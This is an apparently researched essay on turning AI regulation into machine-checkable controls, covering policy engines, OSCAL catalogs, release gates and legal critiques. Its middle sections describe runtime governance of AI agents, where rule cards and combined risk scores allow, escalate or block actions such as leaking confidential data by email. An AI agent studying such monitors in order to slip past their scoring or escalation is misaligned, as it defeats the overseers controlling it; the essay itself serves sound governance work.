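Their main point is that manual assessment can't keep up with modern AI systems, which would be true even if compliance were free. A system may contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and may learn from more data than any team could read. Its developers change it constantly, and some systems go on learning from the data they receive in use. If a team takes three months to assess a credit-scoring system that the developers update every week, the developers will have released a dozen newer versions by the time the team finishes. Hiring more assessors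 would shorten the delay but not remove it.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Ugarte, Guisado et al., 2026) argues that most teams treat compliance as paperwork, separate from the code that trains the model, so an auditor who asks for proof receives evidence that is six months old. The paper gives no data for the six-month figure, but Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* also describes security teams that rely on documents about how a system worked months ago.

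Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how developers put AI principles into practice and found that manually written documentation soon stops matching the code. In one of those studies, Foalem and colleagues examined 85 open-source projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers mostly logged training metrics and system performance and rarely kept fairness measures, so an auditor would often have no fairness records to check.

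*Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2026) argues that a document only records a claim. A manager can write that logging is in place, but this does not show that every decision has a timestamp or that an auditor can trace each decision to the model that made it. A program can check both for every decision.

Marino and Lane propose a program with two parts, an Inspector and a Mechanic. The Inspector receives up-to-date information about everything in the AI system that matters legally, including its data, logs, accuracy and intended use. When it detects a breach, it identifies the provision and the dataset or model at fault. The Mechanic then repairs the fault, for example by correcting the dataset or retraining the model, and the Inspector checks again. This repeats until the Inspector detects no breach. If the repairs keep failing, the program can pause the AI system. A regulator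 or auditor could run the Inspector while the developer ran the Mechanic, which would provide an outside check. The most serious mistake would be to pass a system that breaks the law, because then nobody would repair it.

Marino and Lane propose a blueprint for research and report no working system. Existing tools perform some of the Inspector's functions, but people still have to make most of the repairs.

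### How a policy engine reaches a verdict

A policy engine is a program that takes facts and a rule and returns a decision. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used open-source example, evaluates rules written in a language called Rego. Engineers mostly use it for computer infrastructure, to decide who may open a file or which servers may be reachable from the internet, but it can evaluate almost any rule about structured data.

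Take the bank that wants a trained officer to review every refusal before the customer receives it. In Rego, the rule could read:

```
package loans

default send_refusal := false

send_refusal if {
    input.decision == "refuse"
    input.reviewed_by in data.trained_officers
}
```

The braces contain two conditions, and both must be true. `input` refers to the facts of this case, which the bank's letter system sends with its question. Here, the decision is a refusal, and officer 12 reviewed it. `data` refers to facts the bank stored in advance, in this case the list of officers who have completed the training. If officer 12 is on the list, OPA returns "true" and the letter may go out.

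The line that begins with `default` makes the answer "false" when facts are missing. Without it, if the letter system sent no reviewer's name, OPA would return "undefined", and the letter system would have to handle that result. A careless programmer might write it to send the letter anyway.

OPA makes the decision but does not enforce it, so the letter system has to query OPA before it sends anything and follow the result. Besides a yes or no, OPA can return details such as a list of every violation with an explanation of each. The bank gets the same result whenever the facts are the same, and it can keep each query and result as evidence. The check still depends on a person to keep the list of trained officers correct.

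### OSCAL, a common format for controls and results

Auditors and regulators can check more systems if every company reports its controls and results in the same format. NIST developed such a format for cybersecurity, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe its six document models, which cover a control from its first wording to the repair of a failure. The examples here apply them to the bank.

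| Document model | What it contains | Example for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog | A library of controls | "Bias must not exceed a set threshold" |
| Profile | The controls that apply in one context | The controls for a credit-scoring system under Annex III of the AI Act |
| Component definition | How a system or tool carries out particular controls | The bias test built into the bank's training software |
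| Assessment plan | What to test, when, and against which criteria | Compare outcomes for women and men before each training run |
| Assessment results | Passes, failures, measured values and times | The ratio measured on Tuesday's data, with a pass or fail |
| Plan of action and milestones | Repairs for failed controls | Rebalance the data and test again by Friday |

A company can store all six controls as text files in the system that records every change to its program code. An auditor can then see which version of a control was in force on a given day.

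According to Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, OSCAL is mandatory in FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. They treat this as a model for AI, and cite research in which regulatory technology cut compliance costs by 40% to 70%. That range covers regulatory technology in general, so it does not show how much OSCAL would save on compliance with AI rules. Many security controls, such as a requirement that servers encrypt their traffic, are also easier to code than a limit on disparity in a bank's loans, because the bank must first decide how much disparity is too much.

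### Sixteen properties and three layers

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues found no OSCAL catalogs for the AI Act, so they built their own. They extended OSCAL because software for validating and converting its files already exists. A single OSCAL file can also refer to the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. A company with a unified control set could therefore write each control once, keep its links to all three rulebooks and have software run it.

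The proposal adds sixteen properties, which are labelled fields attached to a control:

| Question | Properties |
|---|---|
| What should the software measure? | The metric, the comparison (such as "at least"), the threshold, and the target (a dataset, a model or the whole system) |
| When and how? | The stage of the system's life, the time window, the method (automated, manual or both), the severity, and the enforcement mode |
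| Why does the control exist? | Links to the risk, the planned treatment, the organisation's objective and its policy |
| Why this number? | The criterion for accepting the remaining risk, the justification for the threshold, and a record of any consultation behind it |

The sample control checks credit data for gender bias. It divides one gender's rate of favourable outcomes by the other's and requires a ratio of at least 0.8. If the ratio is 0.65, an auditor can follow the links from the failed check to the planned treatment (giving some groups more weight in training), then to the risk of discrimination, and then to the bank's objective and policy.

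The justification field cites the four-fifths rule, a 1978 guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. A European regulator may not accept an American employment guideline as the standard for loans, but the field shows where the number came from. A written report that merely called the model fair would not show which standard was chosen.

The software that applies these controls has three layers:

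1. **Policy.** A compliance officer writes the controls in an OSCAL file. Some apply to the data before training and others to the model afterwards.
2. **Evidence.** The developer adds a few lines around the training program. While it runs, seven probes record details such as the software libraries in use, the hardware, and digital fingerprints of the data and model files. A fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor can tell whether the bank tested the same data that it used for training.
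3. **Enforcement.** An engine selects the right metric from a library of 104 functions, calculates it and compares the result with the threshold. It records a finding for each control and opens a repair item for each failure.

The enforcement mode determines what happens when a control fails. "Monitor" silently records the failure for a later audit, "warn" alerts staff while the program continues, and "block" stops the program. The bank might monitor a new metric until it knows the normal range, warn about a small fall in accuracy, and block training on data with a serious gender disparity. The choice should depend partly on how far the bank trusts the measurement, because a faulty blocking rule can stop a good model.

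Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried the software on a credit-scoring model and on a system that outlines anatomical structures in medical scans. Its output passed NIST's format check, which shows that the files were well formed but not that the controls were right. In their table of the three rulebooks, they put Map 3.5, NIST's subcategory on human oversight, beside the AI Act's article on transparency. Software would carry out a control just as reliably if its link were wrong. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the software.

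### Before release and at the release gate

Software can enforce a control during development, at release, or while the system runs. Problems caught early are the cheapest to fix, because a bank can correct its data before paying to train a model. The same control can also take different forms at different stages. In the OSCAL proposal, a control on gender disparity checks the raw data before training, the model's predictions before release, and real decisions once customers are using the system. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues have built only the part that runs before release.

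A release gate is a set of checks that a new version must pass before it goes into use. Nirujan and colleagues describe several designs. Nweke and Yeng, who work on identity systems, link each legal obligation to a control, an automated check and the evidence the check produces. Their gate can block a new version if required evidence is missing or nobody can verify it. Eraganeni and colleagues adjust the gate to the model's risk. A high-risk model needs a fairness evaluation, an explainability check and human approval, while a low-risk model needs only lighter checks.

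A gate deals well with old evidence, because developers cannot release a version without fresh results. It does not help when conditions change but the software does not, for instance when a recession changes who applies for loans. Little evidence exists yet on how gates perform over several years. Nirujan and colleagues found many designs and prototypes but few long-term tests in real operations. In one study they reviewed, Zampetti and colleagues analysed 53,925 open-source projects and found that developers adopted simple tools for tracking experiments far more often than tools for detecting drift or checking models after release.

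### While the system runs

Sharma and Kunkel check individual decisions, using the example of an AI scheduler that divides computing time among research groups. A person writes each obligation as a structured record and approves it, and a compiler turns the record into an automatic check. The scheduler attaches evidence to every decision, and the software tests that evidence against a profile, which is a set of checks for one jurisdiction.

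In one test, the same evidence passed the US and Chinese profiles but failed the EU profile because it contained no explanation. The operator could switch rulebooks without changing the scheduler, which would suit any company that works in several countries. The median check took between 15 and 62 milliseconds, depending on the profile. Because Sharma and Kunkel wrote the profiles and the test cases themselves, their trial shows that switching works but not whether each profile matches the corresponding law.

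Checks during operation matter even more for AI agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as searching a database and then sending an email. An agent may take different steps each time it does the same task, so nobody can test every possible sequence before release.

Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes that each agent carry a machine-readable file of rules. A Policy Card sets out where the agent may work, what it may do and what it must record. Each rule allows an action, denies it or escalates it to a person. A sample card for a bank's payments agent includes these three:

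| Effect | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Allow | The customer has passed the identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is trusted, there is no sanctions match, the payee is not new, and the amount is no more than 2,000 |
| Escalate | The risk score is 0.70 or more, or a new payee would receive 1,000 or more, or the device is not trusted, or the location does not match, or there is a possible sanctions match |
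| Deny | The customer has not passed the identity check, or there is a sanctions match, or the system has detected tampering or a suspected money-mule account |

These three rules do not cover every payment. A payment of 500 to a new payee fits none of them, so the bank would need another rule or a default, as it did for refusal letters.

Mavračić calls the working cycle Declare-Do-Audit. Before the agent starts, software checks that the card is complete and consistent, and compliance staff can approve it. While the agent works, it follows the rules and logs the facts behind each decision. Auditors can later replay the logs against the card. A second sample card, for a medical triage assistant, forbids the assistant to diagnose or prescribe and requires it to send a case to clinical staff if vital signs are missing. Remote clinics can have an exception for up to 12 hours if two people approve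 it.

Each card also lists related provisions in the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The software checks that the list includes at least one provision from each, but it cannot verify that the links are correct. Mavračić reports no live deployment.

### Rules over a sequence of actions

A rule about one action can miss a problem that arises from several. An agent may have good reason to read a confidential database or to email someone outside the company, but if it reads the database and then sends the email, it may have leaked confidential data. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) therefore judges each proposed action in light of the steps before it. It argues that written instructions make a violation less likely but cannot prevent one. Ordinary access permissions, it argues, can block an action but usually ignore what the agent has already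 done.

Some of their rules run before the task starts. They check, for example, that the agent has a recorded owner and purpose and that nobody has altered it since it was registered. The others run before each step. Every rule *j* gives a score from 0 to 1, the probability that the next action would break that rule:

π_j(A, P, s*, Σ)

Here A is the agent and its registered details, P is the path of steps so far, s* is the proposed action, and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The shared record matters when two agents work on opposite sides of a barrier, such as a bank's advisers and its traders, because neither agent's own history would reveal a breach. A policy engine combines the scores of all *n* rules:

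v = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2) … (1 − π_n)

Suppose an agent has read data rated 3 on a five-level sensitivity scale and now proposes to send an email outside the company. The rule on data leaks gives a score of 3/5, or 0.6. The agent has also used half of its permitted steps, so the rule on task length gives 0.5. The combined score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. Depending on the organisation's thresholds, the engine allows the action, steers the agent (by pausing for human approval, for instance) or blocks the action and ends the task.

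Ten rules that each give 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, so many small concerns can block an action that no single rule would have blocked. The formula gives a true probability only if the rules are independent and their scores are accurate. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that scores in current software indicate how serious a concern is, and that nobody has yet calibrated them against real violations. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, a company that develops an engine of this kind.

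*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) uses a fixed order of priority to make the final decision. One matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. An action that matches no rule goes to a person, which would settle the case of the 500 payment. Evidence must also be of the required type, so ten weak documents cannot replace one approved change record.

Their engine records which version of the rules produced each decision. When a law changes, as the AI Act did in July 2026, a company can load the new rules and still reproduce an old decision under the old ones. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues did not see the engine wrongly allow any action in 60,000 synthetic cases. Fixed rules made the engine predictable, but in another 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules, it was sometimes more cautious than two human annotators, and a language model came closer to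 their judgements.

### Continuous auditing and AI Verify

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) applies the same approach to a whole audit. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, published the specification in January as TS 104 008. It compares the method with a traditional audit step by step:

| Step | Traditional audit | Continuous auditing |
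|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The audit team identifies them for each audit | The organisation settles them beforehand in a formal specification |
| Planning | The team sets the scope and criteria and considers the risks | The same, plus turning the requirements into metrics and setting up the software |
| Evidence | Auditors interview staff, observe work and read documents over a fixed period | Software collects measurements continuously |
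| Analysis | Auditors compare the evidence with the criteria, often using judgement | Software compares the measurements with preset thresholds |
| Reporting | A formal report at the end | Regular updates to the system's conformity status |
| Follow-up | A separate check on repairs | The next round of measurements shows whether the repair worked |

In a traditional audit, a person looks at the evidence and decides whether it is good enough. In continuous auditing, people decide in advance what to measure and what result is good enough, and software applies those criteria until somebody changes them. This is faster and more consistent, but a badly chosen threshold can keep producing clean reports for months.

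ETSI says the AI Act does not require this method, but ETSI expects future harmonised standards to call for continuous assessment. An organisation can use the method to assess itself or have a third party do the assessment. In a proof of concept, Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried an earlier form of the method on a system that answers questions about medical images.

Singapore's AI Verify toolkit automates less, because people still answer its process checks, including those on human oversight. In the OSCAL proposal's terms, its technical tests supply a metric but no threshold or enforcement mode. A company that wanted to block models that score poorly would have to choose a threshold and connect the test results to a release gate.

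This restraint spares the Singapore government from deciding how much bias is acceptable in each industry. It also means that two companies could draw opposite conclusions from the same poor result.

### What supporters leave to people

Supporters of coded controls accept that people must interpret the law. Sharma and Kunkel leave that work to compliance staff, and their software begins only after someone has approved the wording of an obligation. The engine from Mohsenzadegan and colleagues applies policies that an organisation has already chosen to encode, and they say it does not decide whether the organisation complies with the law. ETSI likewise expects an organisation to work out which requirements apply before continuous auditing begins.

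Kaptein and colleagues' engine can reject an agent that has no risk class on record, but it does not check whether the class is right. If the bank mistakenly recorded its credit-scoring agent as low-risk, the agent would pass this check and might then face weaker rules at every later step. To choose the right class, someone has to understand both the law and the business.

Organisational duties are also hard to code. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cover Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act but leave out Articles 16 and 17, which deal with the provider's wider obligations and its quality management system. Software can confirm that a quality manual exists and that a manager signed it, but an auditor will probably have to talk to staff to find out whether they follow it. Nirujan and colleagues found a similar gap in the research they reviewed, where few studies explain in practical terms who should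 be responsible for a decision or how human review fits into daily work.

A program can make an agent wait for an officer's approval, but it cannot make the officer think before giving it. Kaptein and colleagues warn that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose, because a person with hundreds of requests and little time will tend to approve them all. They propose that the engine select the cases that need a person and show the reviewer what led up to each one.

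Marino and Lane raise a more basic difficulty. To test an Inspector, they would collect snapshots of complete AI systems and have human experts label each one as compliant or as breaching a particular provision. They note that critics see no agreed benchmarks for concepts such as bias and interpretability, and they concede that real grey areas in compliance would threaten the value of the whole approach. If two experts disagreed about the same credit-scoring system, there would be no correct answer to test the software against.

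## The case against: what a legal standard holds that a control does not

Many legal theorists see disagreement between experts as a normal part of the law, whereas Marino and Lane see it as an obstacle to testing their software. Legislators often choose words such as "appropriate" because they want someone to decide later, when the facts are known. A company that turns such a word into a number has therefore changed the requirement, even if the number is sensible. Critics of coded controls have five main arguments, some of them decades older than any AI rulebook.

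### Words left open on purpose

The oldest argument comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates share only some of a car's features, so the word "vehicle" alone doesn't settle whether the ban covers them. Hart calls this uncertainty "open texture", the source of the term "open-textured standard".

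Hart thinks that better drafting can reduce the uncertainty but never remove it. Rule-makers cannot know every situation that will arise, and so they have not fully decided what they want. Whoever banned vehicles preferred quiet to cars but never thought about a child's electric toy car, and so never chose between quiet and the child's fun. When the toy car turns up, somebody has to make that choice. Applied to coded controls, the argument runs:

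1. Rule-makers cannot foresee every case, so their aims are incomplete when they write a rule.
2. General words leave the missing choices to someone who can see the case.
3. A coded control fixes the meaning of those words before the case arises.
4. So the control settles some questions blindly, and sometimes against the purpose of the rule.

In a 1958 debate, Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications, but the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller insisted that the words alone could never decide a case, as Schauer recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008). In Fuller's example, local patriots want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, yet hardly anyone would think the ban was aimed at it.

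The bank's check, which holds refusal letters until a trained officer has reviewed them, could fail in the same way. Suppose an applicant expects a refusal and needs the letter today, because a charity lends only to people whom a bank has turned down. The rule plainly applies, but the delay harms an applicant it is meant to protect.

Hart's own chapter contains the best reply. Legal systems need room for later judgement, but they also need rules that people can apply without asking an official. It hardly matters which side of the road people drive on, as long as everyone knows which. Killing is wrong in almost all circumstances, so a ban with a few exceptions works better than a standard such as "due respect for human life". Reasonable care is different because the right precaution depends on the situation. Stopping to look before a junction is usually a small burden, but it can be a serious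 one if the driver is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital.

This test also helps to sort the AI Act's requirements. Automatic logging and the two-person check on biometric matches are close to rules of the road, while "appropriate" accuracy and "effective" oversight are closer to reasonable care. Hart accepts that every vague standard has some indisputable violations, and software can catch those. For example, it can detect that nobody at the bank is able to override the credit-scoring system, a failure of Article 14 on almost any reading.

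Human auditors also decide what vague words mean. An auditor who accepts a model's accuracy as "appropriate" has implicitly set a threshold but may never write it down, and the next auditor may set a different one. Under the OSCAL proposal, the file contains both the threshold and its justification. A follower of Hart would answer, correctly, that an auditor can change the threshold when an unusual case comes up, but this flexibility is most valuable when such cases are common. When a bank makes thousands of similar decisions a week, consistency may well matter more.

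### Arguing with a rule

In the version of the park example used by COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, someone rides a scooter through the park, having concluded that the ban covers only vehicles that endanger walkers. A police officer disagrees and fines the rider. The rider can take the dispute to court, and the court has to justify its reading of "vehicle". If the officer is replaced by a gate that locks whenever it senses wheels, the rider can't get in and has no fine to challenge.

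Mireille Hildebrandt, the legal scholar who won the funding for the project, builds an argument on this difference. As set out by Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, it has four steps:

1. A text can bear several readings, so a person subject to a legal rule can dispute an official's reading of it.
2. An independent court settles the dispute and gives reasons.
3. A programmer must choose one reading before the program can run, and the program applies that reading at once.
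4. So a coded rule takes effect on its author's reading before anyone affected can object.

Normally, legislators write the law, officials apply it and judges interpret it, so each can check the others. Hildebrandt warns that code-driven law folds "enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". Laurence Diver, who worked on the same project, calls the result computational legalism, meaning rule-following that leaves no room to think about the rule. According to COHUBICOL's *Computational legalism*, even under a tyranny there is some time between a rule's publication and its enforcement, when people can interpret the rule or disobey it. Code can remove that delay, and the people affected often cannot see the code or find out who wrote it.

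Supporters can reply that software need not decide everything, since tools such as Policy Cards can pass difficult cases to a person. But Diver objects in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that whoever writes the code also decides when a person gets involved. The case of the applicant who needs a quick refusal, for example, matches the bank's rule exactly, so no program would flag it as hard. Hildebrandt adds in a position paper that automation bias can influence the person who formally has the last word, and that when software moves some cases up the queue, it pushes others down without anyone having looked at them.

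The affected person therefore needs to be able to start an escalation. Hildebrandt calls for at least an effective appeal, a meaningful explanation of the system's logic, a legal justification for the decision, and an independent court to hear complaints. The explanation and the justification are separate because a bank could describe perfectly how its software reached a refusal without showing that it had any right to refuse.

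A stronger reply is that most of this argument concerns governments that use code to decide people's rights. Diver places the uses of coded rules on a spectrum. At the mild end, software tags statutes to make them easier to search or helps officials draft them. Next come companies that build coded rules into their own systems, then governments that deliver services through code, and finally legislatures that enact code as law. A bank's release gate falls in the second category. The AI Act remains a text, and a court can find that the bank broke it even if every check passed.

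Diver accepts that some uses of code can strengthen legal protection, and recommends treating any coded version of a law as one interpretation with no legal effect of its own. Diver's example of the problems that arise when people forget this is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The Child Poverty Action Group found that the benefit's software departed from the legislation and left staff no room to accept a claim early when fairness called for it. The group thought careful design could have avoided some of these problems.

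Several prominent scholars support the argument, but they did not reach it independently. *Is code destined to supersede law*, a critical reassessment, treats Hildebrandt and two other legal scholars, Brownsword and Lucy, as holding versions of a single theory. Brownsword relies heavily on some of Hildebrandt's arguments, and Lucy builds on both.

A right to argue is also limited in practice because it helps only people who know they have something to argue about. An applicant who is refused doesn't know the model's decisions on other applicants. A program that checks every decision could protect people who would never go to court.

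### Equality in context

Discrimination is the hardest case for coded controls, and also the one where developers have the most metrics to choose from. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, studied how the European Court of Justice and national courts decide claims of indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Their argument can be put like this:

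1. To decide a claim, a court must choose which groups to compare, how much harm is too much and which evidence to admit.
2. These choices involve moral and political judgement, and European courts make them case by case.
3. Nobody can calculate a fairness metric without making the same choices first.
4. So no metric can replace the court's judgement.

Choosing which groups to compare is already difficult. If Amazon recruits with a biased algorithm, a court must decide whether to compare the people it hires with the world's population, with everyone who applied, or only with qualified applicants, and each comparison could give a different answer. In a Danish case about car loans, a lender demanded extra identification from customers born outside the EU, and the European Court refused to treat country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin. Sweden's Labour Court, however, accepted that a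 language requirement for a job could be indirect discrimination against anyone who was not Swedish, although it found the requirement justified.

The *Parris* case shows how far a metric and the law can diverge. A pension scheme paid a survivor's pension to civil partners only if they had entered the partnership before the member turned 60. Mr Parris had been with his partner for 30 years, but the law had not allowed them to enter a civil partnership before he reached that age. He argued that the rule discriminated by age and sexual orientation in combination. The Court held that a rule that does not discriminate on either ground alone cannot discriminate on the two combined. A careful developer who tested outcomes for older gay men would therefore be looking for a harm that this ruling doesn't recognise.

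The Court mostly describes how much disparity is too much with phrases such as "considerably more" and "almost exclusively women", and only occasionally with a percentage.

Wachter and colleagues answer much of this case themselves. They regard the flexibility of European law as intentional and valuable, but warn that it can let companies pick whichever metric makes their system look best. Victims are also less likely to notice discrimination by an algorithm than by a prejudiced manager. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point for evidence. It compares a group's share of the refusals with its share of the approvals, within categories that might explain the difference.

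Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to the bank. Most of the women want mortgages, which the bank often refuses, and most of the men want car loans, which it usually approves.

| | Women among those refused | Women among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| All loans | 42 of 60 (70%) | 58 of 140 (41%) |
| Car loans only | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Mortgages only | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

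The overall figures look bad for the bank, but the disparity disappears within each type of loan. Splitting the figures by loan type is reasonable if women simply wanted more mortgages, but it hides the harm if the bank's advertising steered them towards the loans it usually refuses. A judge can use the statistic to see where to look, but still has to decide whether the bank may divide its customers this way.

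In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell offer a checklist for choosing a fairness metric under EU law. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) maps where the law and the metrics agree and where they differ.

The argument therefore defeats the use of metrics as proof of legal compliance. The OSCAL sample control on gender bias can still warn a bank of possible discrimination, but a pass does not prove that the bank's lending is lawful in Europe, where the law has no counterpart to the American four-fifths rule. A bank could use the same measurement in Europe and the United States but would have to draw different conclusions from it.

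### Work done for the auditor

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, developed the next argument in the 1990s, when audits were spreading from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997) has the subtitle *Rituals of Verification*. In outline:

1. Auditors cannot watch all of an organisation's work, so they inspect its records and its systems of control.
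2. Managers learn which records satisfy an auditor.
3. Producing those records is often easier than improving the work.
4. So as audits multiply, organisations get better at passing them whether or not the work improves.

Power describes two ways this goes wrong. One is decoupling, in which the records have little to do with the work. At the bank, a compliance team might maintain a thorough file on human oversight that no loan officer has ever seen. The other is colonisation, in which the audit reshapes the work. If the auditor counts reversed refusals, officers may reverse a few easy ones every week and neglect the difficult cases.

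Automation addresses decoupling well, because software can collect its evidence directly from the work, but it does much less about colonisation. Hildebrandt quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from a study of audit in British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Software may even make this happen faster. A developer who can run a fairness check in seconds could try forty versions of a model and release the one that happens to pass, though it might be no fairer than the rest.

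Power's account is persuasive, but its popularity is not evidence that it is right. Maltby disputes it in *There is no such thing as audit society*, while acknowledging its extraordinary success in spreading terms such as "audit explosion" well beyond accounting. The argument also needs a comparison with institutions that are not audited, because a bank that does some of its oversight work for show may still treat customers better than a bank that nobody checks.

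In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt argues that principles work tolerably well in medicine because doctors share a basic aim, the patient's welfare, and have long-established professional norms, tested methods for applying them and legal accountability. AI developers largely lack all of these, so a company can endorse fairness without changing what it does. Mittelstadt also co-wrote the paper on why fairness cannot be automated. The two positions are compatible because principles need enforcement, which requires someone who can judge the individual case.

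### Who fills in the blanks

Under the AI Act, European standards organisations do much of the work of turning "appropriate" into something testable by writing harmonised standards at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat the requirements the standard covers as met unless someone shows otherwise.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, criticised this arrangement soon after the Commission proposed it. Their case, together with later criticism, comes to this:

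1. The Act's requirements contain value judgements, including how much risk to people's rights is acceptable.
2. Standards organisations are private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over their standards.
3. The presumption of conformity gives their choices legal weight.
4. So private committees largely decide how much protection people get.

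Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that even ordinary safety standards involve a choice about acceptable risk. They also consider the delegation to standards bodies legally doubtful. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, quotes their complaint about "standardisation bodies with no fundamental rights experience". Veale's *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* goes through the proposal article by article to identify where standards would involve value choices, beginning with risk management. For the credit-scoring system, a risk management standard might have to address how many creditworthy people the bank may wrongly refuse, and the engineers who can measure that number have no special authority to decide what number is tolerable.

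Gornet (2024) argues in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that a laboratory can certify that a product meets a safety norm, but that violations of rights depend too much on context to be certified this way and require a court's decision. Standards can still, in Gornet's view, encourage good practice. *Standardised bias?* questions whether standards on bias are feasible or legitimate. It classes a 2024 European specification on the treatment of unwanted bias as a technical recommendation and reports that further documents on datasets and bias are still in draft.

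The Commission tried to meet part of this criticism. Its draft request told the standards organisations to include human rights expertise and civil society groups, according to CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank. Some critics called this far from sufficient.

Delegation is also an old and respectable technique. Hart describes legislatures that require "safe systems" of work and leave a specialist body to define them for each industry, sometimes after an inquiry with arguments on both sides. Hart had public administrative bodies in mind, so the example supports delegation in general, but not necessarily delegation to private committees. It also suggests that a committee's work should get a proper public hearing. Without written standards, engineers on each provider's own staff would still make the value judgements, with no hearing and possibly no published result.

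The same criticism applies to people who write unified control sets. They have far less power than a standards committee, because their catalogues carry no presumption of conformity, but a company that adopts a catalogue also adopts the choices made in writing it. Butt and colleagues, for example, decided which duties were equivalent and which was strictest.

### What would count for or against each argument

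These arguments lead to different expectations about what will happen as companies and governments code more rules, and researchers could check most of them.

| Argument | Observations that would support it | Observations that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Open texture | Staff keep overriding the same coded rule, or regulators reject its results in cases its authors had not imagined | A coded rule runs for years through changing conditions, and independent reviewers agree with its results, including the unusual ones |
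| Contestability | People cannot find out which rule affected them, or officials treat a passed check as the end of the matter | People challenge coded decisions as often and as successfully as human ones, and programmers promptly correct the code after a ruling |
| Context | Courts find discrimination in systems that passed the chosen metric and clear systems that failed it | Courts in several countries adopt the same statistic and usually decide in line with it |
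| Audit as ritual | Pass rates rise while complaints, surprise inspections and tests with planted errors show no improvement | Pass rates and these independent measures improve together |
| Delegation | Regulators never look behind a standard, and objections from rights groups leave its text unchanged | Authorities overturn the presumption when the facts call for it, and public objections change the standard |

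## Do the mappings hold up when checked?

Supporters of shared controls estimate how much work a company could save, and critics ask what parts of the law a control leaves out. Both usually assume that the links between rulebooks are correct. Checking a link is simple but slow, because someone has to read the two provisions side by side.

### One published table against its sources

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, who proposed OSCAL as a format for AI controls, include a table pairing seven AI Act requirements with provisions of ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. The NIST provisions are free to read in *AI RMF Core* (2023). ISO sells its standard, but the crosswalk that Microsoft wrote and NIST hosts gives the titles of the ISO controls.

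| AI Act requirement | ISO control, with the paper's label | What the ISO control covers | NIST provision in the paper | What the NIST provision covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | A.5.3, "Risk treatment" | Documenting impact assessments | Manage 2.2 | Sustaining the value of deployed systems |
| Data governance (Art. 10) | A.7.4, "Data quality" | Quality of data | Measure 2.6 | Safety risks |
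| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | A.6.2.4, "Activity records" | Verification and validation | Govern 1.3 | Setting the level of risk management by risk tolerance |
| Logging (Art. 12) | A.6.2.4, "Activity records" | Verification and validation | Govern 1.3 | Setting the level of risk management by risk tolerance |
| Transparency (Art. 13) | A.8, "Transparency" | Information for users and other interested parties | Map 3.5 | Human oversight |
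| Human oversight (Art. 14) | A.8, "Transparency" | Information for users and other interested parties | Govern 6.3 | No such provision |
| Accuracy and robustness (Art. 15) | A.5.4, "Residual risk" | Impact on individuals and groups | Measure 2.7 | Security and resilience |

Of the fourteen references, two fit, A.7.4 for data and A.8 for transparency. Two more fit in part. Measure 2.7 covers the security side of Article 15 but not accuracy, which belongs under Measure 2.5, and A.8 requires information that can help the people who oversee a system. Nine of the remaining ten point to a provision on a different subject. The tenth, Govern 6.3, does not exist, since Govern 6, which deals with suppliers, has only two subcategories. ISO does have controls for technical documentation and event logs, but they are numbered A.6.2.7 and A.6.2.8.

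If the bank tagged its controls from this table, its software would file event logs under A.6.2.4. The file would still pass NIST's format check, but an auditor who asked for proof of verification and validation would receive a record of when the system ran.

The same paper places a medical imaging system under Annex III of the AI Act, but medical devices become high-risk through Annex I, and the rules for Annex I products start eight months later.

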